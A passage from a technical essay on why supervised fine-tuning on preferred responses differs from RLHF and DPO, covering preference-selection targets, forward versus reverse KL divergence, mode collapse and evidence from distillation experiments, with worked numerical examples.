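One way to test this is to work out what $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$ is. Suppose the reference model writes two responses independently and a judge picks one according to the Bradley–Terry model, with true reward $r$. A response $y$ can become the winner by being drawn first and beating the second draw, or by being drawn second and beating the first. Leaving out the prompt, its probability of being the winner is

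$$p_{\text{win}}(y) = 2\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,\sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big)$$

The sum is the average probability that $y$ is preferred to another response sampled from the reference model. With unlimited data and compute, SFT converges to this distribution.

Since the average chance of winning is below 1, no response can more than double in probability. This is because a judge can only choose a response that appears in the pair, and a rare response is about twice as likely to appear in two draws as in one. The RLHF optimum has no such limit, because it multiplies the reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, which can be any positive number.

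Here is an example with three possible responses:

| Response | Reference | Reward | Perfect SFT on winners | RLHF optimum, β = 2 | RLHF optimum, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 3 | 9% | 24% | 62% |
| B | 55% | 0 | 69% | 60% | 34% |
| C | 40% | −2 | 21% | 16% | 3% |

A's chance of being preferred, averaged over the responses it could be compared with, is 0.05 × 0.500 + 0.55 × 0.953 + 0.40 × 0.993 ≈ 0.946, so its SFT probability is 2 × 0.05 × 0.946 ≈ 0.095. For RLHF with $\beta = 1$, the three weights are 0.05 × $e^3$ ≈ 1.00, 0.55, and 0.40 × $e^{-2}$ ≈ 0.05. They add up to 1.61, so A's probability is 1.00/1.61, or 62%.

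SFT on the winners does improve the model here, raising the average reward from −0.65 to −0.14, though RLHF with $\beta = 1$ raises it to 1.81. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves that this kind of selection always multiplies the probability of a higher-reward response by more than that of a lower-reward one, so the improvement is general. But most of the probability that C loses goes to B, which was already common and is only acceptable. A better judge would hardly change this. Even if the judge never made a mistake and A won every pair against B or C, A's probability would reach only 9.75%, the chance that at least one of two draws is A.

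When rewards are close together, SFT on the winners does resemble RLHF, but with a strong penalty. For small $z$, $\sigma(z)$ is approximately $\tfrac12 + z/4$. Writing $\bar r$ for the reference model's average reward,

$$p_{\text{win}}(y) \approx \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\Big(1 + \frac{r(y) - \bar r}{2}\Big) \approx \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y) - \bar r}{2}\Big)$$

This is the RLHF optimum with $\beta = 2$. The rewards in the example are too far apart for the approximation to work well. No other value of $\beta$ fits either, because RLHF would need a $\beta$ of about 2.3 to reproduce the SFT odds between B and C, but about 7.4 to reproduce the odds between A and B. Once a response wins nearly every comparison, a higher reward can barely raise its win rate, so the winners carry little information about how much better the best responses are.

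The factor of two also limits how far SFT can move the whole model. If no probability more than doubles, the KL divergence of the new policy from the reference model cannot exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Models after RLHF are usually much further away. *Beyond RLHF* (2025), a theoretical paper that also trained Pythia models on the Reddit summarization task, reports divergences of about 25 for its 2.8-billion-parameter RLHF model and 24 for the 6.9-billion one. Perfect SFT on pairs drawn from the same reference models couldn't have reached those policies. (Moving further isn't an achievement in itself. The DPO models in the same experiments had divergences of 64 and 54, and GPT-4 preferred their summaries to human-written ones 47% and 56% of the time, compared with 72% and 82% for RLHF.)

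This limit may partly explain why SFT on the preferred responses didn't help in AlpacaFarm, but it doesn't explain why human judges rated the fine-tuned model below the starting model. Perfectly imitating the preferred responses should give a small gain if the judges who chose them share the final judges' tastes, so something else must have gone wrong.

### More candidates per prompt

The limit depends on how many responses the judge sees. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when generative models learn from outputs that users have picked. For example, Midjourney shows four images per request, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like. Some of those picks end up in public training datasets.

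Ferbach and colleagues assume that a user who sees $K$ independent samples picks each with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, which is Bradley–Terry when $K = 2$. A model that perfectly imitates the picks then has the distribution

$$p_K(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{y_1, \dots, y_{K-1} \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{K e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + \sum_{i=1}^{K-1} e^{r(y_i)}}\right]$$

The multiplier is always less than $K$. As $K$ grows without limit, the average in the denominator settles down to a constant and the result becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)}/Z$, the RLHF optimum with $\beta = 1$. Ferbach and colleagues call the connection surprising, because fitting a model to selected samples looks like a different activity from maximizing a reward. (Repeated rounds of selection and training go further still.)

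In this limit Xiao and colleagues' claim is exactly true, but SFT approaches the limit slowly when good responses are rare. In the example, the formula gives A a probability after perfect SFT of 9% with two candidates, 17% with four and 30% with nine, compared with 62% in the limit. Even with nine candidates, the most that InstructGPT's labelers ranked at once, SFT on the top choices would give A less than half its probability under RLHF. To reach 62%, A has to become more than 12 times as likely, which is impossible with fewer than 13 candidates.

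### Where the derivation changes the target

The calculation above contradicts Proposition 4.1, so one of the steps behind the proposition must fail for ordinary preference pairs. The step that fails replaces the reference model with an equal mixture of the chosen and rejected responses.

This replacement has some justification because, when the reference model writes both responses, the winners and losers pooled together follow the reference distribution exactly. In the example, the losers are 0.5% A, 41% B and 59% C, and averaging these with the winners' percentages gives the reference model's 5% A, 55% B and 40% C. If the loss required only an average over the reference model, two samples per record would be enough, because the errors would cancel out over many records.

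The loss requires the logarithm of an average, which is not the same as the average of many logarithms. Each record's term uses only that record's two responses, so adding more records doesn't remove the error. Adding more responses to each record does, which is why the two methods agree in the limit that Ferbach and colleagues describe.

The error changes what the reward model learns. Exact forward-KL imitation would give each response a reward of $\log(p_{\text{win}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, plus a constant. In the example, A would score 0.41 above B, and B would score 0.86 above C. The two-response loss normally used to train reward models, given unlimited data, instead recovers the rewards behind the judge's choices, which put A 3 above B and B 2 above C. With $\beta = 1$, RLHF on the first set of rewards would reproduce the winners' distribution, with A at 9%, while the second set gives the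 RLHF optimum, with A at 62%.

The setup of Xiao and colleagues' dialogue experiment shows why SFT would disagree with DPO and RLHF even if every imperfection were removed. The reference model for DPO had already been through SFT on the chosen responses. If that first stage had been perfect, the reference model would equal $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$, and more SFT on the same responses would change nothing. But DPO and RLHF would still multiply its probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, which would change the model whenever the judge's rewards for two responses differ.

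### When the shared optimum does exist

The two methods can also agree with only two responses per prompt if one source, such as human experts, writes every chosen response and the reference model independently writes every rejected one. No judge compares the texts in this case, because the label depends only on who wrote them. Xiao and colleagues use this setup later in their paper, when they reinterpret DPO as a way to estimate the ratio between two distributions.

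For two responses $a$ and $b$, the probability that $a$ is the chosen one is

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{chosen}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}{\pi_{\text{chosen}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(b) + \pi_{\text{chosen}}(b)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_{\text{chosen}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{chosen}}(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\right)$$

This has the Bradley–Terry form, with $\log(\pi_{\text{chosen}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward. Perfect reward modeling recovers that reward, and RLHF with $\beta = 1$ multiplies $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by $\pi_{\text{chosen}}/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reference model cancels, leaving $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$, which is also the target of SFT.

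This works only if the rejected responses come from the reference model. If a third source writes them, the same calculation gives a target of $\pi_{\text{ref}} \times \pi_{\text{chosen}}/\pi_{\text{rejected}}$, normalized, so RLHF exaggerates the differences between the chosen and rejected sources. Half of the OLMo 3 preference data has this structure. Even with perfect training, SFT on that half would copy the large model that wrote the chosen responses, while DPO and RLHF would have the target above instead.

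Xiao and colleagues state that both responses in a pair typically come from the same reference policy. When they do, the rejected responses are worse than a random draw from that policy because the judge turned them down, so the cancellation doesn't happen.

Proposition 4.1 also fixes $\beta$ at 1. SFT has one target for a given dataset, but RLHF's target changes with $\beta$, so if the two agree at one value of $\beta$, they will generally disagree at others. Xiao and colleagues tried DPO with $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. In the three-response example, the optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ gives almost all the probability to A. Real training runs stop long before that extreme, but their targets are still very different from the distribution of chosen responses.

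SFT need not have the worse target, because the factor of two is relative to whichever model wrote the responses. In UltraFeedback, for example, each prompt has four responses from various other models, and the chosen response is the one GPT-4 scored highest. SFT on the chosen responses can teach a weak model to give answers that it almost never gave before. RLHF has to reach such answers by reweighting the weak model's own probabilities, which takes very high rewards. With unlimited training, SFT could therefore end up ahead when the models that wrote the responses are much better than the reference model.

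Unlimited data doesn't make RLHF ideal either. *Beyond RLHF* assumes that there is an ideal language model, and that people prefer one response to another with odds equal to the ratio of their probabilities under that model, raised to a power $\gamma$. If $\gamma = 1$, the ideal model in the three-response example would give A about 95%, regardless of how often the reference model gave it. RLHF with a fixed $\beta$ never matches the ideal model, because the penalty ties the policy to the reference model. As $\beta$ shrinks to zero, the policy goes past 95% and ends up giving only A. In a small simulation with ten possible prompts and ten possible responses, *Beyond RLHF* tuned $\beta$ separately for each amount of data, and RLHF's error still leveled off above zero. Adding a term that rewards the policy for spreading out its probability fixed this. People's choices between two e-mail drafts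 may not satisfy the assumption about preferences that these results depend on, but the results still show that the optimum depends partly on how it is defined, even with unlimited data.

### Why RLHF doesn't use the forward KL

If the difference lies in the target, it seems natural to keep the SFT loss but use the RLHF optimum $\pi^*$ as its target. This means minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which amounts to ordinary SFT on responses sampled from $\pi^*$. Perfect training would then give the same policy as perfect RLHF, even though RLHF minimizes the KL in the opposite direction.

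The difficulty is getting the responses, since nobody can sample from $\pi^*$ directly. *Beyond RLHF* considers this for its own version of the target and finds a problem with each direct method. Computing the forward KL exactly requires a sum over all possible responses, and estimating it from samples requires draws from the target. One can rewrite the forward KL as an average over the policy's own responses, but each response then needs the weight $\pi^*(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$, and computing $\pi^*(y)$ requires the unknown constant $Z$.

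The reverse KL avoids these problems because it averages over responses from the current policy, which are easy to generate, and $Z$ enters only as an added constant that has no effect on training. So RLHF has a practical reason to use the reverse KL, whether or not mode-seeking produces better answers.

In a small enough problem, SFT can reach the RLHF optimum if it is trained on suitably filtered samples. For the three-response example with $\beta = 1$, one could draw responses from the reference model and keep each with probability $e^{r-3}$, which means keeping every A, about 5% of the Bs and under 1% of the Cs. The kept responses would be 62% A, 34% B and 3% C, the same proportions as the RLHF optimum. About 8% of all draws would be kept.

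For real text, the survival rate can be too low for this procedure to be practical, because it can never exceed $e^{-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}$. If the optimum had a KL divergence of about 24 from the reference model, as the RLHF models in *Beyond RLHF* did after training, fewer than one draw in 26 billion would survive.

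## How do the two objectives differ when training is cut short or the model is limited?

If a model can't match its target, or stops training before it does, the direction of the KL divergence affects where it ends up. Forward KL leaves the model too spread out, with probability on responses that are unlikely under the target. Reverse KL tends to concentrate probability on good responses the model already gives often. This difference may explain part of SFT's underperformance, but it can't explain all of it. In the three-response example, training with the SFT loss soon overtakes training with reverse KL when both target the RLHF optimum. SFT falls behind only when it trains on the actual preferred responses.

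### When the model cannot represent the target

The standard illustration fits a single bell curve (a Gaussian) to a target with two peaks. Suppose the target is an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1, centered at −3 and 3. The forward KL is lowest when the fitted curve matches the target's mean of 0 and variance of 10 (1 from the width of each peak plus 9 from their squared distance to the center). This curve is highest at 0, where the target has almost no probability density. About 25% of the fitted curve's samples fall between −1 and 1, compared with 2% of the target's.

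The reverse KL is lowest when the curve is centered almost exactly on one of the peaks. Both peaks give equally low values, so the starting point determines which one the curve ends up on.

| Fitted curve | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 10 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Mean 3, variance 1 | 8.31 | 0.69 |

If the samples near the peaks are good answers and those in between are bad ones, the forward-KL fit produces many bad answers. The reverse-KL fit produces almost only good ones, but all of one kind. A judge who sees one answer at a time would prefer the reverse-KL fit.

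A toy experiment in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) is a closer analogy to language models because it uses discrete tokens. The model writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. The model chooses each token based only on the previous one, so its choice of the last token can't depend directly on the first. The target distribution contains only the starting model's valid sequences, in their original proportions.

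The starting model's output is valid about 35% of the time, and the best forward-KL fit raises this to only 39%. KL-regularized reinforcement learning with $\beta = 0.1$ raises it to more than 99%, but 97% of the output is the single sequence 0, 0, 0. A policy that always starts and ends with 0 produces valid output without its last token having to depend on its first. With $\beta = 0.2$, nearly all the output consists of the three sequences that repeat one token throughout. The policy almost never produces the other six valid sequences, which have about half the probability under the target.

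The targets are almost identical in this comparison, since the RLHF optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ gives invalid sequences less than 0.01% of its probability. The models also have the same limits, so the gap between 39% and 99% comes from the direction of the KL divergence. However, a policy that sees only one previous token is an extreme case, since modern language models can condition on all the tokens they have generated.

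Evidence from real models comes from Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*. They prove that when distillation with the forward KL has converged, the student model's entropy (how spread out its distribution is) has a simple relation to that of the teacher it imitates:

$$H(\text{student}) = H(\text{teacher}) + \mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student})$$

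where every term is an average over the training data. Whatever the student fails to learn shows up as extra spread, in exactly the same amount. The Gaussian example follows the same rule, with an entropy of 2.57 for the fitted curve, 2.11 for the target, and a forward KL of 0.46.

The result also covers SFT, where the teacher is whatever process produced the training text. Here it predicts that the model's entropy will equal its training loss. Zucchet and Linderman tested this on OLMo 2 models of several sizes and found close agreement, both after pretraining and after SFT. So real SFT models do have more spread than their training data, as the forward-KL explanation requires. SFT still lowered the models' entropy overall, because fine-tuning data is less varied than pretraining text.

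### When training stops early

Tajwar and colleagues argue that the two divergences can produce different results even when the model can represent its target perfectly. Developers often stop training early to prevent overfitting, so the loss rarely reaches zero. The model they end up with can then depend on which divergence they minimized, because the two can lead the model through different intermediate distributions before it reaches the same target.

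They study a policy with a fixed list of possible responses and a separate adjustable score (a logit) for each one. Let $p_t(x)$ be the policy's probability for response $x$ at step $t$, $q(x)$ the target's probability, and $\eta$ the learning rate. Their Lemma 6.4 gives the change after one step of gradient descent:

$$\text{Forward:}\quad \log\frac{p_{t+1}(x)}{p_t(x)} = \eta\,\big(q(x) - p_t(x)\big) + Z$$

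$$\text{Reverse:}\quad \log\frac{p_{t+1}(x)}{p_t(x)} = \eta\, p_t(x)\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p_t(x)} + \mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q)\right] + Z'$$

The constants $Z$ and $Z'$ are the same for every response and keep the probabilities summing to one.

With forward KL, the push on a response depends only on the gap between its target and current probabilities. With reverse KL, the push is the policy's current probability of giving the response, $p_t(x)$, multiplied by a second factor. If the target is the RLHF optimum, that factor is the difference between the response's reward minus its KL penalty and the policy's average for the same quantity, divided by $\beta$. A policy that learns from its own samples gets few chances to learn from a response it rarely gives, however good that response is.

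Theorem 6.5 compares the two updates on a pair of responses in three cases. The result in each case holds for suitable constants, which set the thresholds for "clearly" and "well."

1. The policy gives both responses the same probability, not too close to 0 or 1, but the target clearly favors one of them. Reverse KL moves the two further apart than forward KL does.
2. The target gives both responses the same probability, well above what the policy gives either, and the policy gives one clearly more than the other. Reverse KL favors the more common response, relative to forward KL.
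3. The target gives both responses the same probability, well below what the policy gives either, and again one is clearly more common. Reverse KL cuts the more common response harder, relative to the other, than forward KL does.

The second case looks most like mode-seeking. Suppose a policy gives three responses 20%, 5% and 75%, while the target gives them 45%, 45% and 10%. The forward-KL changes are proportional to +0.25, +0.40 and −0.65, so the rarer of the two good responses gets the larger boost. The reverse-KL changes are proportional to +0.41, +0.17 and −0.58. If training stops soon afterward, the reverse-KL policy will have concentrated mostly on the good response it already gave more often.

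In the first case, which objective is faster depends on the constants. By Lemma 6.4, reverse KL separates two equally likely responses faster only if their current probability is higher than $(q_1 - q_2)/\ln(q_1/q_2)$, a kind of average of their target probabilities. If the policy gives each response 20% and the target gives them 38% and 2%, reverse KL separates them at a rate of 0.59 and forward KL at 0.36. If the target gives them 50% and 30%, the rates are 0.10 for reverse KL and 0.20 for forward KL. Reverse KL is therefore fast at removing common responses that the target almost never gives, but it isn't faster in general.

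### Which training methods fall on which side

Lemma 6.1 links reverse KL to reinforcement learning methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, and to supervised methods that repeatedly sample from the current policy, select or weight the responses by reward, and train on the result. Lemma 6.3 links forward KL to supervised training on a fixed set of responses, including SFT on preferred responses and a single round of best-of-n selection from the starting model.

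The same SFT loss can therefore behave like either objective, depending on whether the training text comes from a fixed dataset or from the current model. The target in Lemma 6.3 is the reference model reweighted by the rule used to select responses. If that rule selects preferred responses, the target is the distribution of winning responses, which differs from the RLHF optimum.

Lemma 6.2 covers DPO and other methods with a negative gradient, a term that explicitly lowers the probability of rejected responses. Although these methods don't minimize the reverse KL, Tajwar and colleagues also call them mode-seeking because the probability taken from rejected responses goes disproportionately to responses the policy already favors. The lemma proves a weaker claim, that for any model there is some dataset on which the negative term widens the gap between preferred and rejected responses at least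 as fast as training without it. The preferred responses themselves are sure to become more likely only if raising their probability and lowering that of the rejected ones don't interfere with each other in the model's weights.

### The three-response example

The example from the previous section shows how much of the difference comes from the divergence and how much from the data. Response A is rare and excellent (probability 5%, reward 3), B is common and acceptable (55%, reward 0), and C is common and bad (40%, reward −2). The RLHF optimum with $\beta = 1$ gives them probabilities of 62%, 34% and 3%. The table applies Lemma 6.4 to this example with $\eta = 1$. The average reward starts at −0.65.

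| Objective | First change in log-probability (A, B, C) | After 1 step (A, B, C) | Reward | After 5 steps (A, B, C) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL to the RLHF optimum | +0.57, −0.21, −0.37 | 11%, 55%, 34% | −0.35 | 50%, 35%, 15% | 1.19 |
| Reverse KL to the RLHF optimum | +0.18, +0.36, −0.54 | 6%, 73%, 22% | −0.27 | 16%, 70%, 14% | 0.20 |
| Forward KL to the preferred responses | +0.04, +0.14, −0.19 | 5%, 62%, 33% | −0.50 | 6%, 70%, 24% | −0.31 |

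After one step, reverse KL has the highest average reward because it lowers the probability of C, the bad response, fastest. But most of that probability goes to B, which was already common. B reaches 76% after two steps, more than twice its share at the optimum, and then starts to fall. Forward KL raises A much faster and is ahead on average reward from the second step on. A higher learning rate would speed up reverse KL, but its first step would still add more probability to B than to A.

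The third row, SFT on the preferred responses, is by far the slowest. It uses the same divergence as the first row, so the difference between them comes entirely from the target. If developers could sample from the RLHF optimum, imitation would be the better method here. They can't do this for real text, as the previous section explained, so the problem is the available data rather than forward KL.

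The example also makes the explanation harder to reconcile with experiments by Tajwar and colleagues, in which fresh samples and negative gradients helped most when the best responses were rare under the reference model. The reverse-KL update is weakest for rare responses. Their experiments used SFT on real preference data, as in the third row, so a poor target for SFT could account for the result. Another possible cause, which the lemma leaves out, is that language models don't have a separate logit for each response, and making one response more likely usually makes similar ones more likely too.

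### Objections to the divergence explanation

One objection is that language models don't meet the conditions for mode-covering and mode-seeking. In *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024) point out that the Gaussian example needs a student with only one peak and a continuous range of outcomes, whereas a language model chooses from a list of tokens and can give each one any probability. They derive the same two gradients as Lemma 6.4 and show that each is zero only when the student's distribution equals the teacher's. In their toy experiments, students trained with either divergence reproduced the teacher's distribution, whatever its shape, after 200 to 250 passes.

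They do find a difference early in training, when forward KL fits the teacher's likely tokens first and reverse KL fits its unlikely ones first. The three-response example follows the same pattern: forward KL mainly raises the probability of A, and reverse KL mainly lowers the probability of C.

Wu and colleagues then distilled two real teachers into students less than a fifth of their size and measured how closely the students' answers matched reference answers on three test sets. Reverse KL scored higher than forward KL in five of the six comparisons, but never by more than 1.7 points, with most scores between 17 and 29. For the larger student, an equal mix of the two divergences beat either alone on all three test sets. Given such small differences, the direction of the KL divergence alone seems unlikely to produce gaps as large as those between SFT and PPO. Still, distillation gives the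 student the teacher's full probabilities for every token, which is much richer information than preference data.

The convergence result is also limited, because a student with 120 million parameters can't fully reproduce a teacher with 1.5 billion, and real training runs are much shorter than 200 passes. Zucchet and Linderman prove that the two divergences give nearly the same updates when the student is already close to the teacher, so the choice of divergence matters only when the two models are far apart. It could well matter in preference training, since RLHF often moves a model far from where it started.

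Another objection accepts that RLHF concentrates probability but attributes this to the target. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from how the probabilities of two responses, $a$ and $b$, compare at the RLHF optimum:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a) - r(b))/\beta}$$

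If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then with $\beta = 0.001$, a common setting, the better one is about $10^{43}$ times as likely at the optimum. A policy that matched this target would give only the better one, whichever divergence it minimized. The formula also gives the value of $\beta$ at which the optimum switches from a common response to a rarer, better one, which is about 1.25 for A and B in the three-response example. GX-Chen and colleagues predicted a switch at 0.132 in a toy problem, and it occurred between 0.15 and 0.10.

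Other work from 2026 reaches similar conclusions. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse to the goal of maximizing expected reward, which the KL penalty opposes but doesn't remove. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, study reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. They prove that a fixed KL penalty can't stop a policy from settling on a single strategy once the best strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to $\beta$. The same holds for a penalty based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. Their training runs eventually collapsed with either penalty.

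If the target determines how varied the outputs are, changing it should restore variety even when the divergence stays the same. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both answers. All but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer, mostly the one the base model preferred. The researchers then adjusted the rewards so that every good answer had the same probability at the optimum. Many runs now gave both answers about equally often, even though they still minimized a reverse KL.

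The theory fits the ordinary runs less well. When two answers have equal rewards, the formula keeps their ratio the same as in the reference model, for any $\beta$. A policy that drops one of them entirely has therefore gone further than the target alone can explain, unless the reference model almost never gave that answer.

Dymetman found a clearer case of this in the toy experiment with three-token sequences. When the policy could see all the previous tokens, it could represent the target exactly, and the target was varied. The policy still collapsed when trained with a small $\beta$, because the early steps pushed it toward a few valid sequences before it could get near the target. Starting from a policy already trained with a moderate $\beta$ greatly reduced the collapse. So early training can produce mode-seeking even when neither the target nor the model's capacity requires it, much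 as Tajwar and colleagues argue. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) likewise attributes part of the lost variety in models trained on automatically checked answers to reverse KL, and argues for other divergences.

Replacing the KL penalty in RLHF with a forward KL penalty does not cleanly test these differences, because it also changes the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the new optimum is $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda - r(y))$, where the constant $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The new objective's gradient is generally not that of a forward KL to any fixed target. In the three-response example with $\beta = 1$, the new optimum gives A 74%, B 18% and C 8%, which puts more probability on both the best and the worst response than the usual penalty does.

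Zucchet and Linderman ran a cleaner test, keeping the target fixed and varying only the divergence and the source of the training text. They distilled larger Qwen3 models into one with 0.6 billion parameters, on math problems. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whether the text came from the student or the teacher. Training on the student's own text raised entropy slightly, but this effect was two to three times smaller than the effect of the divergence. The direction of the KL divergence therefore affects how concentrated a real language model becomes.

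More concentration does not always make a model better. In another of their experiments, Olmo 3 7B learned to answer chemistry questions by imitating a copy of itself that had extra feedback on the task. Training with reverse KL made the model's entropy collapse and hurt its accuracy, while a mixture of forward and reverse KL kept both stable.

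## What role do rare responses play?

Rare responses could make SFT underperform in two ways. The trained model may still give poor answers that are individually unlikely but together common enough to matter. It may also almost never give excellent answers that the reference model seldom produced. The long-tail explanation, which concerns the poor answers, is partly right because SFT usually leaves more of them than RLHF does. But minimizing forward KL does not by itself add probability to the tail, and much of the bad text is already in the training data. For rare excellent answers, RLHF has no clear advantage, because it can reinforce only responses that the policy generates.

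### Does forward KL overestimate the tail?

An exact forward-KL fit reproduces the frequencies in the data, so a response that makes up 60% of the data gets 60% of the probability, and one that makes up 0.1% gets 0.1%. It therefore doesn't have the effect Xiao and colleagues describe when they write that mass-covering "encourages assigning equal probability to all responses in the dataset", and that this overestimates the long tail of the target.

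Equal probabilities can still appear, because in real datasets almost every response is unique. A model that memorized ten different responses to a prompt would give each a probability of 10%. If two of the ten were poor, the model would answer poorly 20% of the time, the same rate as in the data. In a small dataset, the poor responses included get too much probability and those missing get too little, but on average these errors cancel out. Many preference datasets have only one preferred response per prompt, and memorizing that response would leave no tail of rare responses.

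So the tail grows only if something prevents an exact fit. Limited capacity can prevent one, as when a single bell curve fitted to two peaks puts a quarter of its samples between them. Unfinished training can too, as in the three-response example, where minimizing forward KL to the RLHF optimum still left the bad response at 15% probability after five steps, though its target was 3%. Limited data also matter because the model has to extrapolate to new prompts, and a mode-covering loss favors spreading probability across more responses.

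A language model can give too little probability to sequences in the true tail and too much to text that doesn't belong there, so "overestimating the tail" may be the wrong description. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) tested this with artificial languages, for which the true probability of every sequence is known. GPT2-medium models trained on these languages consistently gave rare sequences too little probability, even with more training data, and gave the missing probability to other sequences.

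### How small errors add up

A language model chooses one token at a time, so a small leak at each step can affect many responses. If each token has probability $\varepsilon$ of being a bad one, independently of the others, the chance of at least one bad token in a response of $T$ tokens is

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^T$$

If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of being bad, the chance that a response contains at least one bad token is 10% for 100 tokens, 39% for 500 and 86% for 2,000. Some bad tokens are harmless and others ruin the whole answer, so these figures are only a rough guide to quality.

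Forward KL penalizes such a leak only lightly. Suppose the target gives the bad tokens a combined probability of one in a million at each step, while the model gives them 0.1%. This adds about 0.001 per token to the forward KL and 0.006 to the reverse KL. If we treat the bad tokens as a single option, then under the update rules in Tajwar and colleagues' Lemma 6.4, reverse KL pushes their probability down about seven times as hard as forward KL does.

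Decoding settings can remove many of these unlikely tokens without further training. Top-p sampling, a common method, draws only from the most likely tokens, keeping just enough to reach a chosen total probability. Unlikely tokens also can't explain the gap that Stiennon and colleagues found between SFT and RLHF, because all the summaries in that study were generated at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token.

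### Evidence from distillation

The best evidence that forward KL leaks probability onto unlikely responses comes from distillation. In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained small student models to follow instructions by imitating larger teachers. They argue that forward KL causes this leakage when the student is too small to copy the teacher fully. Their method instead minimizes the reverse KL to the teacher on text the student writes. They compared it with ordinary SFT, SFT on the teacher's responses, and forward KL on the teacher's token probabilities.

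The results fit the capacity argument fairly well. With a 13B OPT model as the teacher, MiniLLM's lead over the best alternative shrank as the student grew. On one test set scored by GPT-4, the lead was 8.0 points for a 1.3B student, 2.7 points for a 2.7B student and 1.2 points for a 6.7B student. The GPT-2 students showed no such steady trend.

When the reference answer had at most five tokens, forward and reverse KL did about equally well, but MiniLLM did better on longer answers. Gu and colleagues also measured how much extra error builds up when a model continues its own text instead of the training text. This error kept growing for the forward-KL students but stopped growing after about 150 tokens for MiniLLM.

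MiniLLM changes both the divergence and the source of the text, so its results can't show which of the two helped. Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, report results that separate them. This table shows how closely the answers of a 1B Llama 3.2 student, taught by a 3B one, matched reference answers (ROUGE-L, averaged over five test sets):

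| Training text | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | 22.9 | 26.7 |
| Student's own text | 23.5 | 27.1 |

Here the choice of divergence made a difference of nearly 4 points, and the source of the text made a difference of about half a point. On fixed text, the advantage of reverse KL was 1.7 points for a pair of Qwen3 models and only 0.2 for a pair of OPT models.

Luong and colleagues attribute the advantage partly to vocabulary size. In a toy experiment with 1,000 possible outputs, training with either divergence gave students similar distributions, as Wu and colleagues had found. With 50,000 outputs, reverse KL converged much faster because it soon stopped adjusting the many outputs to which the student assigned almost no probability.

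Ignoring the tail has a cost, though. Luong and colleagues split the reverse KL at each position into two parts, where $m$ is the correct next token, $q_m$ is the student's probability for it, and $\hat q$ and $\hat p$ are the student's and teacher's distributions over all the other tokens:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}\big((q_m, 1-q_m)\,\|\,(p_m, 1-p_m)\big) + (1-q_m)\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat q\,\|\,\hat p)$$

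The student can lower the last term by learning the other tokens' probabilities or by raising $q_m$. In one comparison, the student's average confidence was 0.91 after training with reverse KL and 0.75 with forward KL. Replacing $(1-q_m)$ with a constant removes the second option, so the student has to learn the other tokens' probabilities. Compared with ordinary reverse KL, this change raised the average score by 0.4 points for Qwen3 and Llama and by 2.0 points for OPT. The students did better when they learned more about the less likely tokens, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that reverse KL helps only by ignoring them.

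How much of the tail a model keeps can be set separately from the direction of the KL. *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) splits reverse KL into a term for fitting the teacher and a term for the student's entropy. With the usual equal weights, the optimum is the teacher's own distribution, including its tail. Changing the relative weights makes the optimum a sharper or flatter version of that distribution. If a teacher gives one token 90% and ten others 1% each, doubling the weight on the fitting term squares these probabilities before normalizing, which cuts the ten tokens' combined share from 10% to about 0.1%.

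These results apply only partly to preference training. A distilled student is usually much smaller than its teacher and learns from the teacher's probabilities for every token. In AlpacaFarm, the preferred responses came from the same model that was then trained on them, so limited capacity is unlikely to explain SFT's poor result there. That explanation is more plausible when people or much larger models write the responses. Distillation also gives both divergences the same target, whereas SFT on preferred responses and RLHF generally have different targets.

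### When the poor responses are in the data

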